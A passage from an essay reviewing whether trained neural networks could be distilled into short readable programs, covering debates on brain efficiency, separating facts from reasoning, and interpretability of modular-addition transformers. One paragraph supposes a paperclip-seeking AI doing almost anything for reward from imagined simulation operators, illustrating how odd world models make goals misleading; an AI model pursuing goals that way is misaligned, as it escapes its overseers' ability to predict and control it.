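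The commenter also pointed out that rule-based systems fell behind in speech and vision in the 1990s, and that Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense as logical statements, never caught up. The commenter doubted that decades of further work would have helped. Another participant accepted that networks work better but challenged the word "inevitable", since people could agree to use a worse method if it were safer. That is a fair reply about policy, but accepting a worse method means giving up the hope that the explicit code would be faster or more capable.

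### Arithmetic as a special case

In the discussion of *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, Seth Herd conceded that an explicit algorithm could replace a network for arithmetic, but for little else. Herd called arithmetic a closed skill, meaning that we know exactly how it works and have nothing more to learn about it. Perception, planning and writing poems, Herd argued, depend on a broad web of associations between meanings. Herd, who reports a couple of decades of work on neural networks and human cognition, expects networks to remain the efficient way to do these tasks.

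Herd thinks that people plan by something like Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible sequences of actions and spends more time on the promising ones. The search procedure is easy to write as code, but its power depends on good guesses about which actions are relevant and how well each is likely to turn out. Large networks supply those guesses, and Herd doubts that anyone could compress those networks efficiently into an algorithm. Distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, would probably do about as well as anything could. On this account, extraction would produce a small program that still has to call a large network at every step.

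Herd also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and arithmetic are easy for computers, while vision and walking, which people find easy, are hard for them. The paradox is real, but it partly reflects what programmers can put into words. We can state the rules of chess because we made them up, but the process we use to recognise a chair is hidden from us. That explains why handwritten vision programs were bad, but not how short the best one would be.

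RicG similarly argued that if we knew exactly how GPT-4 writes a poem, poetry would be a closed skill too, so calling arithmetic closed may only describe what people have understood so far. RicG then asked for any non-trivial algorithm that works best inside a network and would run worse as code. Herd offered no example and admitted to not yet having justified the claim that most thinking resists conversion. RicG's only examples of the opposite kind were tasks that programmers already understood. Both were relying on intuition. Herd's intuition has somewhat more support, because perception has remained hard to program despite far more effort than arithmetic required, but that effort went into writing programs by hand and hardly any of it into extracting them from trained networks.

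Herd also worries that converted code can't go on learning. This matters most for new and important problems, which Herd thinks benefit most from further learning. Converting the network again after each update would avoid the problem, but whether it saves compute overall depends on how much each conversion uses. If a conversion uses as much compute as a million answers from the network, and the code halves the compute per answer, the conversion breaks even after two million answers. A chatbot updated monthly would easily give that many answers between updates, but a robot that learns from every step would not.

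### An efficient brain

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics and machine learning, argues that if brains already do nearly as much as physics allows with their energy, and neural networks resemble brains, then an AI could not become enormously more efficient by rewriting itself. He is arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has claimed that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum.

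Cannell's earlier post *Brain Efficiency* makes the physical case, starting from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer must release as heat to erase one bit. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argues that reliable switching needs up to about 1 electronvolt, that wires lose energy along their whole length, and that each connection in the brain performs an approximate multiplication. From these estimates, he concludes that the brain uses 10 watts, perhaps ten times the minimum its computation requires.

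Physicists have disagreed about how efficiently the brain uses energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert argues that because the brain uses so much energy, evolution presumably optimised it heavily. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks the brain is very unlikely to compute anywhere near Landauer's limit, and notes that some biological systems use billions of molecules to send about five bits.

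The main reply to Cannell is *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil. It argues that a computer can recover part of the energy that represents a bit, so reliability need not take fifty times more energy. It also points out that no physical law requires a computer to multiply the way the brain does. Cannell's figure for one 8-bit multiplication is about 6,000 electronvolts, while DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for a digital multiplication below 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy that represents a bit, and conceded that he should have said so more often.

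A prize contest on the question went against Cannell. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a calculation for 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable. Given a 1-watt signal, the cable turns 0.906 watts into heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's supposed minimum of around 10. The organiser, who had once given a talk promoting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it but still thought many of his points about design trade-offs were sensible.

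The energy that a task takes is the number of operations multiplied by the energy of each one. Cannell's physical argument bears only partly on the question of extraction, because it concerns the energy of each operation, whereas an explicit algorithm would save energy by needing fewer operations. A machine that added a million to a number by counting up in ones would be wasteful even if every step used the least energy that physics permits. *Brain Efficiency* acknowledges this limit in its footnotes, where it excludes the efficiency of the algorithms that people learn and grants that the brain is probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers.

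In a separate argument about the number of operations, Cannell notes that people recognise objects in a tenth of a second to a second, and that each stage of processing in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes roughly ten to a hundred steps. He takes this as a sign that the brain's circuits are close to the shortest possible. But billions of neurons can act within a single step, so a computation with few steps can still contain a vast number of unnecessary operations. One commenter expected that engineers could remove many of the brain's neurons without changing much of what it computes, as they already do with artificial networks.

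Cannell makes his broader case in two posts from April 2023. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* rejects Yudkowsky's picture of the mind as "spaghetti code", a set of special-purpose tricks that a better programmer could tidy up. Cannell thinks that the brain uses one general learning method and that its abilities depend mainly on how much computation goes into training. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* adds that evolution explored designs for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at the same one, which engineers have since rediscovered, so a radically better design would have to be a rare one that both searches missed. This is the same historical argument that 1a3orn makes, and the bias that the two searches share weakens it in the same way.

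The second post also makes a more original argument, that the size a model needs depends on the complexity of the world it has to predict. A tiny program can predict everything that happens on a Go board, so a network for Go soon stops improving as it grows. The real world is far more complex, and larger networks keep predicting it better. If that is right, the task itself requires a large model, and a rewrite that kept all the ability would also have to be large. A commenter objected that AI also beat people at Dota 2, a video game far more complicated than Go, and asked how complicated a task must be before brains catch up. That objection challenges Cannell's claim that large brains lose at Go because it is simple, but not the link between a world's complexity and the size of model it needs. Even if that link holds, some weights in today's networks may be unnecessary.

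Other commenters objected that the argument proves too much, because two cases suggest that better software can matter enormously on similar hardware. Human brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people have transformed the planet. Einstein did far more for physics than an average person whose brain used about the same power. Cannell attributed the human advantage to language and culture, which let brains share what they learn, and called this a transition that can happen only once. He answered the Einstein example by saying that fame exaggerates differences in ability and that the best human minds are near a ceiling. These replies are plausible, but they are guesses about history, and Cannell calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

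Cannell was also arguing against a much larger efficiency gain than extraction needs. Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI to become many factors of ten more efficient within days, which Cannell thinks is improbable. In a footnote, he says he has found room for "perhaps a few" factors of ten, although he expects powerful AI to need much of that just to exist. Code that ran a hundred times faster than the network it replaced would fit within that room.

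## The view that a short core can be separated from a large store of knowledge

A language model that answers a question about tires needs at least a way of working out the answer and the fact that tires are usually black. The part that works out answers might have a short program even if the facts need a great deal of storage. Both sides so far have mostly ignored this division and treated a trained network as a single thing that either has a short program or doesn't. People who do make the division disagree about what belongs in the short part. Some include only the learning algorithm, while others also include general methods of reasoning that the network picked up in training.

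### Where the facts go

Steven Byrnes gave the tire example in a LessWrong discussion he opened in 2025. Yudkowsky had complained in a tweet about AI systems made of billions of inscrutable numbers, and Byrnes asked what the readable alternative would look like. If programmers wrote facts about tires into the source code, it would be longer and more complicated than any ever written, because there are many types of tire, not all of them are black, and muddy ones stop looking black. The code would be too long for anyone to understand. If programmers left those facts out, the code would have to be a learning algorithm that finds out about tires by itself. That algorithm could be short and clear, but the code that trained GPT-3 was also short and clear.

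Byrnes also asked whether a much smaller network would help. People might be able to read a network of 175,000 weights instead of 175 billion, but it would have fewer than nine weights for each of the 20,000 words the average adult knows, including everything the person knows about what that word refers to.

One commenter suggested a third option, in which a learning algorithm stores each concept in a data structure with a known format. A reader could then look up any one of a billion concepts and see how the program uses it. Byrnes's dilemma shows that the facts have to be stored somewhere, but it doesn't rule out storing them in a readable form. Ordinary training doesn't impose such a format, though.

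In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) recommend Byrnes's second option, which is to understand a network through its objective, architecture and learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short way to judge a position in Go, and they think a player who had learned any small number of rules would still improve a lot by learning the rest.

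They think everyday knowledge is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. No general principle implies any of this, so a learner has to get it from the world.

This is good advice for anyone who wants to build another network, but it is less useful for finding out what a particular network does, since the same 200 lines of microgpt can learn people's names or city names. Lillicrap and Kording don't rule out extraction. They say that people may one day find an "intermediate language" in which they could write a Go-playing network directly, or that a future AI may understand networks that people can't.

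### The cognitive core

Karpathy would include more in the short core. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that training on internet text gives a model knowledge and, as an unrelated effect, builds small circuits and algorithms for solving problems. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep the algorithms, which he calls the cognitive core. The model would then look up facts when it needed them. He suspects that knowledge holds today's models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. People are poor at memorising, and he thinks this forces them to find general patterns.

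Karpathy guessed that a very good core could fit in a billion weights. In an earlier post, quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, he had said a few billion. Patel expected the core to be far smaller, since models with 20 billion weights already did better than the original GPT-4, which he estimated had over a trillion. Karpathy replied that it probably takes at least a billion weights to do anything interesting.

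Karpathy's billion-weight core would be a great reduction, but it would still be a neural network. Someone would have to extract an algorithm from it to get the readable code that RicG hopes for.

Karpathy conceded that the core needs some basic knowledge, because a model that has to look everything up can't reason internally. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that there is a single core. He says that a version of himself with the same raw intelligence but far less knowledge would in practice be rather dumb, as young people can be. Knowledge is hard to separate from reasoning. For example, an engineer planning a bridge uses the fact that metal expands when heated as a step in reasoning.

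Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoners, had a more ambitious version of the same idea. According to a commenter in Byrnes's discussion, before language models they assumed that an AI's decision-making could be detached from its world model and connected to another one, that people could understand the decision-making, and that its description would be much shorter than the world model's. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has this form. A single equation specifies how it chooses, and everything it knows is in the programs it weighs.

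The commenter argues that language models violate all these assumptions. The same weights store a model's knowledge and produce its decisions, and even concepts such as "hypothesis" and "causality" have to emerge in training like any others. As models get larger, their decision-making also becomes more complicated instead of closer to a simple theory.

Another participant still hopes to find something like AIXI inside a trained network. Researchers could then leave the world model unreadable and replace only the part that holds the system's goals. But the same participant noted that the new goals would have to refer to concepts in the world model, and the network's concept of a human or of kindness might differ slightly from ours. Another commenter warned that an odd world model could make even readable goals misleading. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips might do almost anything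 if it believed it lived in a simulation whose operators would reward it with real paperclips. A short decision procedure therefore wouldn't be enough to predict what the system does.

### Separating skills from facts in trained models

*Digital Metabolism* (2026) calls the mixing of reasoning and facts "parameter entanglement" and says it wastes computing capacity. Several recent experiments have measured how much the two are mixed.

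Facts and skills seem to place different demands on a network's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 questions whose answers can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the year in which an obscure institution was founded. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Among models of the same size, newer ones improved on older ones by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If facts compressed as well as other abilities do, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month. Li cites an estimate that the number of weights needed for a given level of general capability halves about every three and a half months. This suggests that skills can still be compressed a good deal but obscure facts can't. It doesn't show how small the skills could get, or that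 they use different weights from the facts.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate the weights themselves. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss changes when someone nudges a weight matrix in a particular direction. If many inputs rely on a direction, its curvature is high on average over a large sample of text. If a direction serves only one memorised passage, it matters a lot for that passage but hardly affects the average. The team removed low-curvature directions from three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. The original model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word, and the edited one completed 3.4%. Other abilities survived to different degrees:

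| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The results at the top and bottom of the table fit Karpathy's view, but the arithmetic result doesn't. Arithmetic is a clear example of a procedure, yet the edit harmed it more than factual recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out exactly the same working as the original, ending in 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that it calculates with precise directions that few other tasks use. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

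The method also affects some types of fact much more than others. The model kept nearly all its accuracy on common types, such as a country's largest city, but lost 78% of its accuracy on the rarest type, the names of companies' chief executives. The edited matrices are as big as before, so the experiment separates some functions without producing a smaller core.

A language model's store of knowledge is less orderly than a database, which uses one entry for the capital of France to answer every question about it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages in the training of OLMo-3 7B, asking about each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In 47.9% of cases where the model already knew a fact in one format and was competent at another, it failed to produce the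 fact in the second format.

Elhelo and colleagues then searched other models for small groups of components that recalling a fact depends on in only one question format. In tests on countries' official languages, switching off such a group in OLMo-2 7B cut accuracy on that fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. Extracting a table of facts from such a model would be harder because each fact would have several partial copies, tied to different kinds of question. One entry in the table could then replace all the copies of a fact.

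There are also broad differences in how models process factual and reasoning tasks. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how widely one model spreads its attention and how many entries in its internal vectors stay close to zero. These patterns differed systematically between benchmarks that mostly test facts and those that mostly test reasoning. Wang and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, since most tasks need both, and don't claim that the patterns cause the model's answers.

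### Keeping facts out of the weights

Some researchers train a model not to memorise facts, so that they don't have to separate them afterwards. In Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues' *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), a language model first marks specific facts in a Wikipedia collection, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and copies them into a database of 54.6 million entries. A new model then trains on the marked text. The training program ignores this model's errors on the marked values, so training does not adjust the weights to memorise them. The model learns to write a database query and continue from the answer.

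This model has 382 million weights, and 31.9% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were correct. An ordinary model of the same size and training scored 14.0%, and Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0%. On tests of language understanding, this model did about as well as the ordinary one.

In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written query with a vector taken from the model's internal activations, which allows more flexible searches. One of their models has 360 million weights and a store of about 240 million facts. It scored 21.2% on a set of deliberately hard factual questions, against 0.3% for an ordinary model of the same size. A version trained on more text scored 21.7%, above Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025. That comparison is a bit unfair, because the questions are about Wikipedia-style facts, which the small model could look up.

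A better test is to run the model without the store. The 360-million-weight model's score on the hard questions then fell to 0.7%. Its score on completing factual statements fell from 47.4% to 27.4%, well below the ordinary model's 46.3%, so training had kept many facts out of the weights. The model still had some factual ability, since its biographies scored 18.7% for accuracy, compared with 10.0% for the ordinary model's.

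These results are good evidence that a network can work without memorising most specific facts, but they don't show that the remaining computation is short. Feldman and colleagues moved facts out of the network without making it smaller, so it still uses 360 million weights for everything else, including the hard task of choosing what to look up. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the version trained on more text made most of its errors by fetching the wrong fact and very few by misusing the right one. The models are also small, and tests of language understanding are much easier than the problem-solving that Karpathy wants from a core. The store doesn't have to be readable either. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), a small model fetches extra blocks of weights instead of text.

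Psychology experiments provide a different test of how small a core can be, because many of them give people nearly all the information they need. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a model called CORE that reads the transcript of an experiment and predicts which button the participant will press next. Its memory is a matrix. At each step, CORE slightly weakens the old contents, compares the new input with the memory's prediction, and stores the difference. Learned weights determine how quickly it forgets and how strongly it stores the difference. The model stacks several of these memories.

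Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. It predicted new choices better than Centaur, a language model adapted to human behaviour that has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters. In simulations, CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original studies. These included all 11 effects in experiments on exploration but only 7 of 12 in experiments on language and social judgement, where people often rely on knowledge from outside the laboratory.

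This pattern fits the idea of a small core and a large store, but predicting button presses is a narrow task. CORE's principles are also short in the sense Lillicrap and Kording mean. The principles describe an architecture and a rule for updating memory, while the numbers used to make the predictions still come from training.

### Building the structure in

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, gave Byrnes a different reason to want readable systems. Leahy's rule of thumb is that engineers make a complex product secure by restricting how they build it, rather than securing it afterwards. Proving that a program is secure can be easy if its programmers used a suitable formal language and sensible patterns, but it is usually miserable to prove even simple things about a program file downloaded from the internet. Leahy thinks some methods would probably produce safe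 thinking algorithms reliably, but he is much more doubtful that anyone could take 175 billion numbers from ordinary training and prove them safe.

Leahy's example was the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. In 2025 mathematicians still had no proof despite decades of effort. A messy program could easily contain a puzzle like this by accident. One commenter objected that mathematicians had proved a good deal about the problem. Another added that the conjecture had been checked for every number up to 2⁷¹, which covers any starting number that fits in a 64-bit integer. Leahy admitted that the wording was imprecise but maintained that proofs about simple systems often take far more effort than people expect. Byrnes suggested, as a clearer example,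 that it is easy to write a program that will definitely stop, but nobody can tell whether some programs written by other people ever will.

The argument is about proof, so it doesn't rule out extraction. Researchers can recover an algorithm by experiment and test how well it matches the network without proving anything. But a faithful extraction would copy any mess in the network, and Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs code that people can prove things about. Training that produced tidier networks would help their plan.

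The models with external stores are a modest example of what Leahy recommends. Because training kept the marked facts out of the weights, Zhao and colleagues could make their model forget a set of facts without retraining, by deleting the database entries. On a standard test of forgetting, it then behaved like a model that had never seen them. The results of Elhelo and colleagues suggest that in an ordinary model, an edit that removes a fact from one kind of question may leave it available to other kinds.

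However, this restriction applies only to facts, and ordinary training still produces everything else in the network. Leahy's approach would need a similar restriction on how the network reasons that doesn't make it much less capable, but Leahy didn't propose one. When programmers wrote the reasoning by hand, as in Cyc, the result was readable but performed much worse.

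## A worked example: networks that learn modular addition

RicG's example of a network that ordinary code can replace was a small transformer trained on modular addition. Researchers have reverse-engineered such networks in more detail than almost any others. These networks are a good test of what extraction produces, because the ideal program is known in advance.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113, where 60 + 70 equals 17. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested the network on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, as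 it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed jump, called grokking, meant that the weights now contained a method and not only memorised answers.

### Adding by turning a circle

The method treats numbers as angles. Nanda and colleagues found it by applying a Fourier transform to the network's weights. The first matrix consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the later layers used five of them.

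For a wave of frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network turns the input a into a point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Raising a by 1 turns its point by the angle w, and 113 such turns bring the point back to where it started. Attention and the ordinary layer then combine the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

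sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The result is the point for a + b. If the sum reaches 113 or more, the point has just gone round the circle again, so nothing needs to subtract 113. The last matrices then give a score to every possible answer c from 0 to 112:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only when c is the correct remainder. The network adds the scores for the five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and outputs the answer with the highest total.

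With a modulus of 5, we can do the whole calculation by hand. Take 3 + 4, which should give 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a turn of 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their coordinates are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59. The point (−0.81, 0.59) is at 144 degrees, which is the position of 2. Frequency 2 doubles all the angles. The scores are then:

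| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone would give the right answer the highest score, but using both widens the gap. The wider gap matters more with a modulus of 113, where at any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1. Different wrong answers score high at different frequencies, so no wrong answer scores close to 1 at every frequency. If the network's five frequencies count equally, the best wrong answer totals about 2.6 and the right one totals 5.

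Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing or removing parts of the network's computation. Of the 512 neurons in the ordinary layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing everything from the output scores except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse. These results are evidence about the network's internal steps as well as its outputs.

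The network was this tidy partly because it was trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and the circle method needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does. The network had learned the method before its accuracy jumped, and the jump came as weight decay removed the memorised answers. In these experiments, networks trained without weight decay or something similar never grokked.

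### The network and the one-line program

The network has about 227,000 weights, and computing one sum takes roughly 280,000 multiplications. In Python, the same function is `(a + b) % 113`, which takes one addition and one remainder.

Writing out the network's mechanism as code gives a program between these two. It needs a table of 113 cosines and 113 sines. The identities take four multiplications at each of the five frequencies, and scoring takes two more for each possible answer at each frequency, so the total is 20 + 1,130 = 1,150 multiplications. That is about 240 times fewer than the network uses, but still far more work than adding two numbers should take.

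Recovering the mechanism gives only this middle program. Getting the one-line program also requires recognising the function. A programmer who notices that the angle of the final point already gives the answer can stop scoring 113 candidates. One who notices that going round a circle is the same as taking a remainder can drop the circle as well. Both steps are easy here, but they come from knowing mathematics rather than from the weights. Recognising the function doesn't require opening the network either. Anyone could guess the rule from a list of the network's answers, and Nanda and colleagues chose the rule before they trained anything.

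The middle program is better evidence for RicG's view than the one-line program, because it does far less computation than the network without using a better algorithm. But the network was also far bigger than it needed to be, since its answers depended on only about ten combinations of its 512 neurons. Nobody knows whether a language model has that much spare capacity.

Even the mechanism can be hard to see without the right mathematics. Earlier researchers reported that networks that had learned modular multiplication used every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traces this to the order in which they had listed the numbers. With a modulus of 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so 2 × 4 becomes 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶, which is 1. If we list the numbers by exponent, multiplication turns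 into addition and the circle method reappears. Without this trick, someone might have concluded that the network had no short description.

Simpler weights don't necessarily make the mechanism easier to find. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, a 2024 paper, restricted each weight to two or three possible values. The networks learned circle methods similar to those in networks with unrestricted weights, but the same analysis gave noisier results that were harder to read.

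### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues had described one method that a network can learn for modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and found that a small change in the network's design could lead to another. They used a modulus of 59, and in some of their transformers they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both inputs equally. These transformers used a method that the paper calls the pizza.

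A pizza network averages the two points on the circle, which gives their midpoint. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. A clock network has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, but a pizza network needs only absolute values, which a pair of ReLU units can compute.

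The pizza fails when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The formula for the score shows the same weakness:

score for c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor falls to zero when two numbers are at opposite points on a circle, so that circle can't separate the right answer from the wrong ones. Networks make up for this by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

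Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues didn't explain how those networks worked. So even when a one-line program can do the task, working out how one network does it doesn't guarantee that we know how another does.

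Both teams had also left a gap in the middle. They described what went into the ordinary layer and what came out, but not how its ReLU units turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for pizza networks. They showed that the layer does numerical integration, which means estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron has its own phase φ, a shift of its wave along the circle, and supplies one rectangle. With the phases spread fairly evenly, the sum comes close to an exact integral over all phases from −π to π:

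∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is the clock's score, apart from a constant. In the network studied most closely, the rectangle approximation differed from the exact value by only 3% to 5%.

Yip and colleagues also found that the neurons carried a weaker wave at double the main frequency. This second wave raises the right answer's score exactly where the pizza method is weak. As a result, the clock formula explained more of the variation in this pizza network's scores than the pizza formula did (98% versus 86%), which made the two methods harder to tell apart.

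### Looking for one algorithm

Later work tries to treat the variants as versions of a single algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, five whole numbers below 15 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, but only one of them, 14, also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

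A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into factors like this, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do an approximate version of the same thing. Each neuron responds only when the answer lies in a band of neighbouring positions on the circle for its frequency. Neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, so the bands together identify the right answer. They proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number used by trained networks closely matched this growth across a wide range of moduli. They can't explain why some one-layer networks use every available frequency instead of a handful.

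Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and compared how groups of neurons represented the inputs. Networks that were supposed to use the clock had the same disc of midpoints as pizza networks, and so did a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If this is right, then for more than two years researchers had an account that predicted the outputs well but got an internal step wrong, even though accounts of small networks like these are much easier to check than accounts of larger ones.

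The most complete explanation so far covers a simpler design with no attention. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 512 neurons with a modulus of 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, determined by its random starting weights. A single neuron gives a noisy score. For an idealised version that squares its inputs instead of using ReLU, they proved that the noise nearly cancels if the neurons cover all frequencies and phases evenly. This leaves a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at double each input. For 3 + 9, the main peak is at 12 and the false ones are at 6 and 18.

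This theory also explains an odd result from He et al. When they replaced ReLU in a trained network with the absolute value or the square, accuracy stayed at 100%, but it dropped to 4%, about the same as guessing, with a function that returns its input unchanged. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value. Across evenly spread neurons, the input terms cancel out, so the network depends only on the absolute values.

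*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, a paper from March 2026, reports a qualitatively different pattern of weights in ReLU networks trained on this task. Researchers were thus still revising the explanation more than three years after Nanda and colleagues published their account, even though the function these networks compute can be written on one line. Some of this work may carry over to language models, since *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that one with 8 billion weights reuses a single addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours.

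### Shorter proofs as a sign of understanding

Researchers need a way to measure how much each of these competing accounts explains. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using an account to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Someone can prove such a bound without understanding the network by running it on every possible input, but the proof is enormous. A good account shortens the proof by letting it cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues therefore judge an account by the length of the proof, measured in arithmetic operations, and by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the actual accuracy.

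The experiment used transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with nearly 17 million possible inputs. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, and the network copies whichever number gets the most weight. The figures below are averages for 151 networks.

| Basis of the proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
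| Running every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Splitting the network into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Using the whole account of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker. Gross and colleagues found this trade-off between a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee across 102 ways of building a proof.

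The guarantee weakens because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything the account leaves out. For example, the shorter proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. This is nearly true, but the proofs must still allow for the largest error the small remainder could cause. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees in networks where the simplification was more accurate, so the guarantee depends on how faithful the account is as well as how short the proof is.

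Compact proofs measure only how well someone has recovered a network's mechanism. Recognising the function doesn't help with these proofs. Python can find the largest of four numbers with `max(a, b, c, d)`, but knowing this doesn't show whether a particular set of weights does the same.

Gross and colleagues see small errors with no pattern as a major obstacle. When they simplified each of four matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the guarantee became worthless, although the actual error was small. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a short program could match a network closely in practice, but proving the match would take a lot of computation.

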